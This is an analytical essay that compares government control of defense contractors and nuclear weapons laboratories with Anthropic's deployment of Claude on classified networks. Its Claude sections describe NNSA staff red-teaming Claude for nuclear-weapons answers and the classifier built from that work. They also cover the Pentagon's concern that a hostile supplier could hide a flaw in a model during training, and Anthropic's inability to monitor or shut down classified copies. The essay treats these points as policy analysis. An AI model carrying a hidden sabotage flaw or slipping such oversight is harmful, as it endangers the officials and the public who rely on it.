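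Priority-rated orders under the Defense Production Act go further, because a company must accept them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019), it may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one. Orders rated DX come before orders rated DO, and both come before unrated orders. If a manufacturer has promised ten sensors to an airline for 3 June, and a DO order requires the same ten by that date, the manufacturer must fill the DO order first. The company normally has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order, but in an emergency it may have as little as six hours. A copy of the rules on CustomsMobile shows that the duty to accept was still in force in May 2025.

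Under the Defense Production Act, a company may refuse a rated order if it doesn't supply the item or if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The rules therefore let the government get existing products ahead of other customers, but don't normally let it demand new ones. Whether an AI model with its usage limits removed would be a new product is unclear. That question became practical in 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic.

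### The dispute over F-35 technical data

The US military operates more than 800 F-35s but cannot fully maintain them without their manufacturers, because it lacks some of the technical data (engineering drawings, repair manuals and similar documents) that mechanics need. Lockheed Martin is the main contractor for the aircraft, and Pratt & Whitney for the engine.

The government's rights to such data depend mostly on who paid to develop it. The government has unlimited rights if it paid the full cost, and narrower rights if the company paid. The law also gives it unlimited rights to the data it needs for operation, maintenance, installation and training, except for "detailed manufacturing or process data". Officials told GAO that maintenance often requires this kind of data, so the two sides disagree about what the government may ask for. Even unlimited rights are of little use if the contract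 didn't require the company to deliver the data.

GAO recommended in 2014 that the Pentagon work out which F-35 data it owned and which it still needed. The program did not release an intellectual property strategy until July 2025. In the meantime, GAO's *F-35 Aircraft* (2023) found that missing technical data was one of several problems slowing maintenance, and that the Pentagon wanted more control but had not decided which jobs to take over from the contractor. Many projects to help military mechanics do more of the work never started, because the data cost too much or negotiations with the companies dragged on.

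By 2025, mechanics needed contractor support to repair significant corrosion, and there were too few contractor staff to do it quickly. Program officials had to use the contractor's computer systems to see current data because the copies the company formally delivered were often out of date. The Pentagon then drew up a new maintenance plan that requires an extra $13.7 billion through 2031. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the plan did not address the data problem. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report* explained that the contractors own the data.

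The share of time in which an F-35 could fly at least one of its missions fell from 67% in fiscal year 2021 to 44% in 2025, and the missing data is only part of the cause. The Pentagon's F-35 office mainly blamed a shortage of spare parts, slow repairs and years of spending too little on maintenance. The Pentagon also helped create the data problem, because in the past it often preferred to leave maintenance to contractors and so bought less data. Lockheed Martin calls the government's current demands for data "aggressive" and has warned investors that these demands could make its intellectual property harder to protect.

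The Pentagon also depends on Lockheed Martin for spare parts. It pays for access to a pool of parts that the company manages, according to POGO's *The F-35 and the Captured State*, an article by a group that investigates government waste. The government owns those parts until someone installs them in an aircraft, yet GAO found that the Pentagon had no records of how many it had bought or where they all were. In December 2025, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that Lockheed Martin had received full payment even though the aircraft had been ready only half the time, according to American Machinist's *Pentagon Blocks Release of F-35 Report*.

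The Pentagon has spent more than a decade trying to identify, negotiate for and buy Lockheed Martin's data on aircraft the Pentagon owns. If the government directed Lockheed Martin, it could have ordered the company to hand over the drawings. Poor management, rather than a lack of power, may explain some of the difficulty, because a more determined buyer could have paid for the data at the start, when it had the most leverage. Either way, the company made the final decision about its data, despite the government's heavy spending.

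### Galbraith's case for nationalization

In a 1969 *New York Times* article, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that the big defense firms were already public firms and that the government should nationalize them. He pointed out that they used government-owned plants, relied on money that the government advanced, and sold nearly everything to it. *Are defense firms really public firms?* (2018), a post on the defense procurement blog Acquisition Talk, summarizes him as saying that these firms made a mockery of free enterprise by calling themselves private.

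In the takeover that Time's *The Troubled Blue Yonder* described, the government would give a company's shareholders US bonds in exchange for their shares once the company's dependence on government business passed a certain level. According to the article, there was some logic in this, because the state could then keep skilled teams together when orders were slack. Lockheed Martin, with 72% of its sales to the US government, would be an obvious candidate.

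Galbraith described the money accurately, but a company can depend on a customer without taking direction from it. The Supreme Court later relied on much the same distinction in *Rendell-Baker*. Lockheed Martin's managers choose which contracts to bid for, and the company has told investors that it may pass up future programs if a fixed price makes them too risky. It also plans the research it funds itself. The government lets contractors recover much of that spending through contract prices, which gives them a reason to study what the Pentagon might want, but officials do not choose the projects.

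According to Acquisition Talk's *JK Galbraith and getting the wrong answers to all the right questions* (2021), Galbraith also believed that no competitor would ever displace the large corporations of his time. Lockheed Martin now counts startups among its competitors, which weakens the case for treating the big firms as permanent public institutions. But the F-35 program shows how hard it is to replace a supplier once the military has bought its aircraft.

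A better argument for calling these companies public rests on government control, not revenue. Acquisition Talk's *The defense industry and the road to nationalization* (2022) quotes Judson, a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, who told a 1975 hearing that the combined controls on suppliers could turn them into "a quasi-nationalized segment of our economy". Together the controls are substantial, but most concern the price, quality and secrecy of what the government buys. Lockheed Martin can accept all of them and still decide what to develop with its own money and whom to appoint.

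A recent executive order is harder to dismiss. It could limit dividends, share buybacks and executive pay at certain contractors after the Pentagon finds they have missed performance requirements. Directors and shareholders normally make those decisions. Lockheed Martin's annual report, filed in January 2026, says the Pentagon is expected to carry out the order through a new contract clause. A customer may reasonably penalize late deliveries, but Judson's warning would look much more accurate if officials used the clause to run the company's finances more generally.

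### Lockheed Martin's scores

In the scores below, which are for mid-2026, Lockheed Martin's designs and technical data stand in for model weights. The scores exclude the government-owned sites that the company has managed.

| Criterion | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Government say over research | 0 | Agencies specify what they buy, and the company plans its own research |
| Custody | 0 | The company keeps the current F-35 data on its own systems, and the military cannot do some repairs without it |
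| Exclusivity | 0 | The company chooses its customers within general export and priority rules |
| Security clearances | 0 | Staff need them for classified work |
| State equity | 0 | There is no known government stake |
| Joint command | 0 | The company's managers direct its employees, including those who work alongside the military |

Stimson Center's *Is nationalizing the defense industry such a bad idea?* discusses a suggestion from within the Trump administration that the government partly nationalize companies such as Lockheed Martin. The equity score could change if the government did so, but a suggestion alone doesn't affect it. As for joint command, federal procurement rules generally stop agencies from supervising a contractor's employees as if they were agency staff. Navy maintainers on the Littoral Combat Ship, another program involving Lockheed Martin, told GAO that they cannot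 move contract repair work from one ship to a more urgent one.

Scoring clearances takes some judgment, because the government can in effect veto a chief executive by refusing a clearance, and the scale gives a 2 when officials decide who may lead a company. Lockheed Martin still scores 0 because the board chooses its leaders and officials only decide whether to trust those leaders with secrets. Every company with a facility clearance accepts this condition, so a cleared chief executive at an AI lab would be weak evidence of fusion.

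Exclusivity could produce an even worse false alarm. The US government controls Lockheed Martin's foreign sales, and many foreign buyers purchase through the government instead of from the company. US sanctions have made it harder for Lockheed Martin to get the export permits it needs for a Turkish helicopter program. Officials therefore decide who may buy its main products, which would score a 2 if the scale were read literally. Lockheed Martin scores 0 only because the scale exempts export rules that apply to a whole industry. Such control also hurts Lockheed Martin less than it would hurt a lab, since the company never expected to sell fighter jets to the public.

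Lockheed Martin can decline new work, but it could hardly stop selling to the Pentagon altogether, because it would lose 63% of its sales. A lab that earns most of its money from businesses and consumers can refuse more easily. If such a lab still felt unable to turn down a Pentagon request, dependence on Pentagon revenue would not explain it, and the terms of its contracts would be a good place to look for the reason.

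## The contractor-run nuclear weapons laboratories

Lockheed Martin and its predecessor Martin Marietta also ran Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, from 1993 to 2017. The company worked in government buildings, on government designs, and the government paid its costs. Under this arrangement, called government-owned, contractor-operated, the state owns a site and its products, and a private organization runs the site under contract. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the two laboratories that design nuclear warheads, work the same way. The operators are legally separate from the state but make few of the biggest decisions, so these laboratories are a good benchmark for fusion.

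### The University of California's contract for Los Alamos

The model took shape in the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program to build an atomic bomb, which General Leslie Groves of the US Army led from September 1942. The Army needed someone to employ the scientists at its new laboratory at Los Alamos, and in February 1943 it began negotiating with the University of California. By then the Army had the site, the main equipment and a scientific director, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom Groves had picked. Seidel's *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense*, a history written at Los Alamos in 1992, concludes that the contract looks like an afterthought.

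Nobody told the university's governing board, the Regents, what the laboratory was for. Their negotiator, Robert Underhill, heard only that the laboratory would never have more than 250 people or cost more than $7.5 million a year. The final contract, dated 15 April 1943, made the university responsible for business management and purchasing. No university representative at the site had authority close to that of Oppenheimer or the military commander.

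Two months earlier, the *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (Groves and Conant, 1943) had put the whole project under a Military Policy Committee of officers and science administrators, with Groves as its executive. James Conant was a senior science adviser to the government. Oppenheimer was to run the research so that it reached the committee's goals as early as possible. A separate commanding officer, who reported to Groves, was responsible for the soldiers, the housing and the guards.

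The letter also included a plan to make the scientists commissioned officers sometime after the start of 1944. Two physicists Oppenheimer wanted, Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, thought a military setting would be bad for research, according to the history *The Manhattan Project*. Bacher joined but handed in a resignation that would take effect the day the laboratory became military. The Army never carried out the plan. Groves told the university's president that the best scientists already had war work and, as civilians, could choose their jobs, so he needed an employer they would accept. The university's name helped with recruiting, and individual scientists had more bargaining power than the university did.

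After the war, the university gave notice more than once that it wanted to leave, and each time the government asked for an extension. Underhill complained that the government was directing the university's technical staff. Groves had also appointed the laboratory's next director, Norris Bradbury, without consulting the university. By late 1947 Underhill expected pressure from the White House, and he wanted everyone to understand that the university was "simply lending a name and holding things together".

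In Seidel's account, the university stayed at Los Alamos largely because of money for another project. Its star physicist, Ernest Lawrence, wanted $9.6 million from the government for a new particle accelerator at Berkeley and urged the university to keep Los Alamos. In January 1948 the government offered to treat the university as little more than its agent at Los Alamos, and Lawrence got his accelerator. Justice Marshall's later warning about the power of a state that pays the bills fits this case well, because the university was legally free to leave but the same officials controlled a grant it badly wanted.

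### The Atomic Energy Act

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* moved control of atomic energy from the U.S. Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president appointed. The armed forces kept some influence. An officer had to head the Commission's weapons division, and a committee of Army and Navy representatives could object to the Commission's decisions and have the dispute taken to the president. The Commission could make weapons only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year.

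The act made the Commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. A company that lawfully made some with its own money received compensation but could not keep title to it. The Commission also had to own every plant that could produce enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Private companies could run these plants, but only under contracts that required frequent inspections and forbade subcontracting without permission. The act also ended patents on inventions that were useful only for weapons or for producing fissionable material.

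Its secrecy rules went further than the property rules. "Restricted data" meant all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power, until the Commission decided that publication was safe. The definition applied no matter who had produced the data or paid for the work, whereas ordinary classification, which rests mainly on presidential orders, covers information that the government produces, owns or controls. A professor who worked out a better bomb design at home, without seeing a secret document, would be holding restricted data from the first page of notes. Anyone who passed restricted data on with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

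A new act replaced this one in 1954 and allowed private companies to own reactors, but it kept the rule on restricted data. It is still unclear whether the Constitution lets the government silence people who never had access to its secrets. In 1979 the government won a temporary order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

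An equivalent law for AI would give the government title to any model above a certain capability level as soon as training finished, even if private investors had paid for everything. The lab's own notes on how it trained the model would be secret too. The government has much less power when it only holds a copy of a model under a contract.

### Sandia and the contract without profit

Sandia began as the part of Los Alamos that assembled bombs. The University of California thought ordnance work was unsuitable for a university in peacetime, and the Commission wanted an operator with factory experience. The Commission chose AT&T, the telephone company, which owned the manufacturer Western Electric and the research center Bell Telephone Laboratories. *Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman, 1988), a history that Sandia published, describes how the Commission's chairman gave President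 Truman draft letters to AT&T. In the letter he sent on 13 May 1949, Truman wrote of an opportunity to render "an exceptional service in the national interest", and Sandia Lab News (2019) traces the laboratory's motto to that phrase.

The request that AT&T run Sandia was awkward because the Justice Department had sued the company four months earlier to split off Western Electric. AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, pointed out that the government was trying to break up the combination that made the company suitable for the job. Justice Department officials told the Commission they had no antitrust objection to the contract, but they did not drop the suit. It ended in 1956 with an agreement that restricted AT&T but let it keep Western Electric. The fusion at Sandia did not extend to the parent company, since AT&T was running a weapons laboratory for the state while fighting it in court over its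 telephone business.

Wilson insisted on taking no profit and no fee, partly because AT&T could suffer bad publicity if it made money from weapons. General James McCormack, who headed the Commission's weapons division, preferred to pay a fee so that the Commission could "make AT&T pay for blunders". In return for giving up the fee, Western Electric got a loose standard of performance. The contract required "good industrial practice" instead of listing in detail which costs the government would cover.

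A new subsidiary, Sandia Corporation, took over on 1 November 1949 with $1,000 in capital, which it put into US savings bonds. The government owned the buildings and furniture, and the company paid its bills from a government bank account. The Commission could demand any record and decided whether anyone could patent an invention made there. It also accepted liability for accidents, including those caused by the company's negligence. In 1979 staff showed a visiting US marshal a box containing a $1,000 bond, supposedly everything the company owned.

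Phillip Wesson, the corporation's secretary, wrote that under such a contract the contractor "in effect is an agency or instrumentality of the Government". He was arguing for indemnity, so he had a reason to stress the company's closeness to the state. The Supreme Court disagreed in 1982, when it let New Mexico tax Sandia Corporation and two contractors at Los Alamos because they were separate enough from the federal government. That ruling was about tax liability and gives little evidence of who chose the work, which matters more for recognizing fusion.

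### Today's contracts and federal rules

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a branch of the Energy Department, now oversees the weapons laboratories. According to NNSA's *FY 2025 Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan* (2024), the US government owns Los Alamos, the Energy Department has custody of it, and a company called Triad National Security manages and operates it. Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Management Program Moves Ahead Without Protests* lists the University of California, Texas A&M University and Battelle, a nonprofit research organization, as Triad's main partners. Triad's contract, awarded in 2018, could last ten years.

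Operators now earn a fee that depends on annual grades. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) rated Triad "Very Good" overall and gave it 89% of the available award fee. Just under $10 million of the fee depended on the nuclear weapons goal, while the laboratory's budget was roughly $4.9 billion. In its detailed grading, NNSA credited Triad with delivering the first approved plutonium core for a new warhead almost three months early and with moving toward round-the-clock shifts, a required outcome. NNSA also noted that the laboratory carried out only five of ten planned weapon experiments at one test facility.

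Officials can change the work partway through the year. In July 2025, NNSA paused some activities "based on administrative priorities", which delayed equipment for a program that converts plutonium to oxide. A revision to NNSA's *FY 2026 Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan* for Livermore added required outcomes for the second half of the year. Livermore's operator earned about $46.6 million of a possible $51.1 million for fiscal 2025, according to *What NNSA's FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us About Lawrence Livermore* by Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors the laboratory. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) for Sandia shows that its present operator, a Honeywell subsidiary, also works for an award fee. Award fees eventually gave the government the financial leverage that McCormack had wanted.

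All three laboratories are also federally funded research and development centers. Agencies sponsor such centers for long-term work that neither their own staff nor ordinary contractors can do as effectively. The procurement rule *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* gives the centers more access to government facilities, employees and data than a normal contract would, including access to other suppliers' proprietary data. In return, a center must act objectively and independently in the public interest, avoid conflicts of interest and fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor.

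A center may not use this access to compete with private companies, because having studied a manufacturer's confidential designs would give it an unfair advantage in bidding against that manufacturer. The center can work for other customers only if the private sector does not offer the work. *FAR Overhaul*, a 2025 rewrite of the rules that the government issued ahead of formal rule-making, limits each sponsoring agreement to five years, renewable after a review. It also bars a center from competing for most federal contracts but exempts the parent company's other businesses. A similar exemption in the older rules allowed Lockheed Martin to sell missiles while running Sandia.

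### What the contractors decided for themselves

The contractors kept considerable freedom over hiring. Laboratory employees work for the operator and are not civil servants. AT&T could lend Sandia an engineer or an accountant from anywhere in its business, though at the start only 14 of the laboratory's 1,742 employees came from the Bell System. Sandia Corporation's own board elected its first president. Under the 1946 act, contractors could not show restricted data to anyone until the FBI had investigated the person and the Commission had approved. The state could therefore reject a candidate but usually did not choose one. Today the government has more say over the director, because management contracts normally require its consent before the operator replaces key managers.

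Scientists also had a good deal of say over methods. In 1944 researchers at Los Alamos found that plutonium from reactors would set off their planned gun-type bomb too early. The laboratory reorganized around implosion, a method one of its physicists had proposed the year before, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium sphere. The Military Policy Committee had set the goal but could not have known how to reach it. Groves then helped decide to freeze the design in early 1945 so that it could be tested that July.

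Something similar is true now. Part of each laboratory's budget goes to research that its own staff propose, and NNSA praised Los Alamos for a record number of proposals for one type of early-stage project. NNSA also praised the research strategy for focusing on the government's priorities, so this freedom has limits. The directors of the three laboratories have stronger protection when they assess the nuclear stockpile, where the government needs honest technical advice. Each year they write their own assessments of whether the stockpile is safe and reliable, and federal law requires cabinet officials to pass these to the president unchanged.

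Seidel judged that the university ran Los Alamos only "nominally" and did not direct the work in any meaningful way. That seems right about the university, but the laboratory's own scientists directed a good part of the work. The US government has not eliminated professional judgment even from nuclear weapons work, so an account of fusion should leave room for it.

An operator can also leave by declining to renew its contract, but the laboratory cannot stop working for the state. The University of California gave up Sandia in 1949, and AT&T gave it up in 1993. The laboratory stayed where it was both times, and when AT&T took over, about 1,700 university employees moved to the new company's payroll.

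### The laboratories' scores

The scores below are for Los Alamos, during the war and in late 2025, with weapon designs and data in place of model weights.

| Criterion | 1943–45 | 2025 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government say over research | 2 | 2 | Officials set the main goals and can pause work |
| Custody | 2 | 2 | The state owns the site, the materials and the weapon designs, and controls their use |
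| Exclusivity | 2 | 2 | Officials decide who gets the weapons, and outside work has to meet federal rules |
| Security clearances | 2 | 2 | Groves chose the director; today weapons staff need clearances and a new director needs official consent |
| State equity | 0 | 0 | The federal government holds no shares in the operator |
| Joint command | 2 | At least 1 | Groves had executive authority in wartime; today the operator's managers direct most daily work |

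The 2025 score for joint command is a minimum because Los Alamos staff also help federal teams respond to radiological emergencies. In fiscal 2025 they supported four events, including the presidential inauguration, and three real incidents. Federal officials normally lead these responses, so the staff involved would score a 2.

Lockheed Martin scored 0 on everything, so five of the six criteria, all except equity, separate the two benchmarks. The state does not need shares in Triad because it owns everything Triad manages and can give the contract to someone else. As expected, a lack of state shares proves very little about fusion. The clearance criterion separated them better than its low ranking suggested, but only because the government has a say in who leads the laboratory.

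A frontier lab could take on some of these features and remain a commercial company. It could work for a graded fee, accept indemnity for dangerous work or place cleared staff in a government building. It could not give the state title to its main models, because it would then have nothing to sell. It also could not accept the ban on competing with private companies, because every frontier lab earns its revenue by competing with them. Investors would have little reason to fund a company that recovered its costs but could not profit from a successful model. And if the state could transfer the lab's researchers, computers and models to a competitor when a contract ended, the lab would manage its business only for the length of the contract.

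An AI lab could still accept all these terms through a subsidiary, as AT&T did. OpenAI's model now runs at Los Alamos, but the company does not operate the laboratory. Even if OpenAI won the contract to run the site, it could keep selling ChatGPT to the public, provided the terms applied only to the subsidiary in New Mexico.

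## Claude on classified networks through Palantir and Amazon

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to intelligence and defense users through two companies that already worked on the government's secret networks, Palantir (a data-analysis company) and Amazon Web Services (AWS, Amazon's cloud business). It did not run a government site or form a subsidiary. Most of this looked like selling through a distributor. The less familiar part is that Anthropic can cut off almost any other customer but, by its own sworn account, cannot switch off a copy of Claude running on a classified network.

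### From a catalog entry to Claude Gov

In June 2024, Anthropic put Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet in the AWS catalog for US intelligence agencies. An agency that bought a model this way still had to connect it to its own files and tools.

In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced a deal under which Claude ran inside Palantir's AI Platform, software that an organization's staff use to search and analyze its data. The planned uses included finding patterns in large amounts of data, reviewing documents and helping officials in urgent situations, with officials keeping authority over the decisions. Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon were all private companies, and nothing in the announcement gave the government a say in Anthropic's research.

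Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) introduced a custom set of models in June 2025. The Pentagon had been using them since March, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a ruling in the lawsuit that followed Anthropic's break with the Pentagon. Anthropic built the models using feedback from government customers. They are better at understanding languages and dialects important to national security, defense documents, and cybersecurity data. They also refuse less often to work with classified material. A model trained to be careful with secrets might decline to summarize a page marked "secret", which would make it useless to an analyst who works only with such pages.

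Claude Gov is available only to users in classified environments. Anthropic said it had put the models through the same safety tests as its other models. Contractors normally shape products to a customer's needs, as Lockheed Martin does with its aircraft. It would be stronger evidence of fusion if the agencies' feedback had changed the Claude that banks and programmers use, but there is no public sign that it did.

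### Who runs the model at each step

To run a commercial model on a network with no link to the internet, someone has to install a copy there, in a data center that the government has approved. The companies' announcement and the later court record show who operates the model at each step.

| Step | Who is in charge | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic | Anthropic trains and tests the model outside the classified network |
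| Accredited cloud | AWS | AWS supplies the computing, in a cloud that the Pentagon's network agency has approved for secret data |
| Cleared intermediary | Palantir | Palantir hosts the model in its own approved environment and connects it to its platform |
| Testing | The Pentagon | Officials can test the model before deployment |
| Daily use | Agency staff, on systems that contractors run | Requests and answers stay on the network, out of Anthropic's sight |
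| Support and updates | Anthropic's cleared staff and the contractors | Anthropic can offer a new version but cannot install it on its own |

Anthropic needed Palantir mainly because approval takes so long. Axios noted that companies selling software for high-security government work need accreditation under various classifications. Palantir was one of the few companies whose environment was already accredited for impact level 6, which covers secret data. Anthropic's own top-secret facility clearance took 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 Anthropic also won approval for Claude at impact levels 4 and 5, but these cover only unclassified data. Claude Gov can also analyze top-secret documents, which are above level 6, so that work needs a separately approved system.

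Anthropic can detect and stop harmful activity on its public service as it happens, but it can't monitor a classified network this way. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads Anthropic's government business, swore that the company has "no ability to access, alter, or shut down" a model on classified systems run by outside defense contractors. Newsday (2026) reported that Anthropic repeated the point to an appeals court in April 2026. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) added that the company denied having any "kill switch" and said the Pentagon can test models first.

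This claim is probably true. Anthropic had a motive to make it, since the Pentagon had called it a potential saboteur, but the Pentagon had just as strong a motive to disprove it and did not dispute the sworn statements. Its lawyer told the district court he knew of no evidence that Anthropic could update its products without the Pentagon's consent, though an audit of the question was still under way. The Pentagon's better argument was about future versions, which Anthropic controls even though the government and its contractors control the copy they have. Claude needs regular updates, and a hostile supplier could hide a flaw in one during training, before any official saw it. Most software carries the same risk.

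### What clearances change for a lab

A security clearance makes a person eligible to see classified information, but they can see a particular file only if their job requires it. With rare exceptions, only US citizens can get a clearance, which rules out many AI researchers. A lab that does classified work therefore has a small group who can see how agencies use the model and a much larger group who train it but can't see this. If a cleared engineer finds that Claude keeps misreading a certain kind of intercepted message, the colleagues who could fix the problem may not be allowed to hear what it is. Someone first has to describe it without revealing classified information, and officials may have to approve the description.

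Clearances also limit what people may publish. Holders sign a secrecy agreement that outlasts the job, and those with access to the most sensitive intelligence must submit related writing for government review. The government enforces these agreements strictly. In 1980 the Supreme Court let it take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without the review he had agreed to, even though the book was treated, for the purposes of the case, as containing no secrets. Such limits are awkward for AI researchers, who are used to publishing their results and discussing them with people at other companies. A cleared researcher can still write about the civilian models but has to leave out what they know from classified work.

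The state can also take a clearance away. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to one, and judges rarely second-guess a refusal. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of staff at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company that employed Chris Krebs, a former official who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. SentinelOne said fewer than ten of its employees had clearances, but Krebs still resigned within days. Officials had no formal power to choose the company's executives, but the threat to its clearances and reputation may have had much the same effect.

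According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (March 2026), its staff and facility clearances were still in place after the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk. It is odd to trust people with secrets while treating their employer as a possible saboteur. The Pentagon may have needed those people while it moved to other models, or one office may not have acted on another's decision. In any case, it had not yet used one of its simplest means of pressure, which was to revoke the clearances.

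A year earlier, in a March 2025 submission for the White House's AI Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) recommended faster clearances for "industry professionals" to help them work with the government. The request was part of a plan to protect labs from theft. The submission also proposed classified and unclassified channels for labs and intelligence agencies to warn each other of threats, modeled on centers that already serve other critical industries. Labs and agencies would also work together to monitor what adversaries' AI can do.

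The security argument is good, because a lab's security team can hardly defend against a Chinese intrusion if nobody on the team is cleared to read the evidence. But the submission did not specify which employees should get clearances, and that matters a great deal for fusion. Clearing a few dozen security staff would change the lab little. If clearances spread to the people who train the main models, officials could remove a researcher from the lab's central work by suspending that person's clearance, even though the lab had volunteered for the arrangement. Cheng and Katzke counted clearances for key researchers among the stronger forms of soft nationalization, and the lab was asking for something close to that.

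### Whether Anthropic had an exclusive deal

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on the government's classified networks. Whether that is right depends on how one counts Microsoft. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies, although that system still needed accreditation.

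Anthropic's complaint, citing a February 2026 New York Times article, described Claude as reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) reports that Pentagon officials said they had cleared xAI's and OpenAI's models for classified use since the feud began. As far as the public record shows, Anthropic was the Pentagon's only supplier of a frontier model for classified systems from November 2024 until early 2026. OpenAI had agreed in January 2025 to install a model at Los Alamos, but that was for the Energy Department, a separate customer.

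No known contract required exclusivity. Palantir called itself the "first industry partner" to bring Claude to classified environments, which left room for others, and Anthropic's complaint mentions partnerships with other national security contractors. The Pentagon also remained free to buy from other labs. It gave prototype agreements to four labs in July 2025, and when it wanted to replace Claude, it approved two competitors and nobody publicly complained that it had broken a promise. A secret exclusivity clause is possible, but only if nobody tried to enforce it.

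A head start is a better explanation. Anthropic began working on partnerships and approvals for government use in 2023, and its facility clearance alone took a year and a half. A competitor that started a year later could easily have spent most of 2025 waiting.

As the only supplier, Anthropic still had some power over the Pentagon. The complaint quotes an unnamed defense official saying that talks continued in February 2026 because "we need them and we need them now." This dependence resembled the Pentagon's reliance on Lockheed Martin for F-35 data, but it was much easier to end, since the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

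### The rules on use

Anthropic's general usage policy lets the company write different rules for a government customer if it judges that the contract and the safeguards will limit the harm. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, an analysis of the company's terms, objects that the public cannot find out which exceptions Anthropic has granted. The objection is fair, because the policy on the website may not describe what the military can do with Claude.

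In 2024 Anthropic published its first exceptions, which allowed selected agencies to use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, for purposes such as fighting human trafficking, exposing covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of military activity. The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, a fairly low tier on Anthropic's scale of how dangerous a model could be.

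Claude Gov came with an addendum that removed more of the civilian restrictions. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, swore that the remaining rules were broad enough to prohibit mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* compared Anthropic's limits on domestic surveillance with OpenAI's ban on "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which may allow legal monitoring.

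Anthropic seems to have relaxed its rules for government customers over time. In 2024 it kept its bans on weapons use and malicious cyber operations for every agency. By 2026 its complaint listed support for military operations, and software projects for offensive cyber operations, among the work that suits Claude. The two positions are consistent if "malicious" never covered lawful government operations, but the emphasis changed. Anthropic made these concessions itself, as suppliers often do for a large customer, and the Pentagon seems not to have objected to the remaining limits until late 2025.

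Anthropic had little means of enforcing those limits beyond training a model to refuse some requests. It would probably have learned of a violation only if a user, contractor or journalist mentioned one.

### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic also worked with NNSA, the agency that oversees the weapons laboratories, on a filter for its ordinary service. In April 2024 the agency began testing whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic could not easily have done this alone, because most of the information needed to judge whether an answer is dangerous is secret. Under the rule on restricted data, a bomb design that testers got out of a model might also be secret.

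For a year, NNSA staff tried to get dangerous answers from Claude in a secure environment. The agency then listed warning signs that separate questions about weapons from questions about energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level that allowed sharing it with Anthropic. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. To test it without handing over users' conversations, Anthropic generated artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked the results, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

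Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported in August that the classifier was 96% accurate. It caught 94.8% of the weapons questions and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that about 73% of the test conversations were harmful, since the missed weapons questions made up 5.2% of the harmful conversations and 3.8% of all conversations. That leaves only about 80 harmless conversations if there were 300 in all. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless conversations would still make no mistakes on 80 of them about one time in five.

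Almost all real users' conversations are harmless, so even a small rate of false alarms matters. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations that only discussed current affairs. Anthropic corrected this by adding a step that evaluates several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught test questions from Anthropic employees who did not know it was running.

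The work on this classifier came closer than anything else Anthropic did with the government in these years to giving officials influence over its civilian product, because a list from a weapons agency helps determine which private conversations the company examines. But Anthropic built the classifier, chose to run it on a share of its traffic and decides how to handle flagged conversations. It also planned to share the method with other labs, which could choose whether to adopt it.

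### Anthropic's scores

The scores below are for December 2025, before the break with the Pentagon.

| Criterion | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Government say over research | 0 | Agencies' feedback shaped Claude Gov, and Anthropic planned its general models |
| Custody of model weights | 1 | Anthropic cannot stop or change a copy on a classified network |
| Exclusivity | 0 | Anthropic sold to the public throughout, and no known term kept competitors out |
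| Security clearances | 0 | Staff need them for classified work |
| State equity | 0 | There is no known US government stake |
| Joint command | Unknown | No public record shows who directs the cleared staff day to day |

Custody is a close call between 0 and 1. Private contractors hold the classified copies, and their agreements with Anthropic presumably require them to stop running the model if Anthropic withdraws permission, which could justify a 0. But if an agency told its contractor to keep the model running, Anthropic would have to sue because it couldn't shut the model off itself, so the score is 1. It is no higher because Anthropic keeps its own weights and can change or sell its main models as it likes.

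The clearance score is easier to support. Anthropic began selling Claude in March 2023, long before its 18 months of vetting ended, so work on its main models cannot have depended on a clearance.

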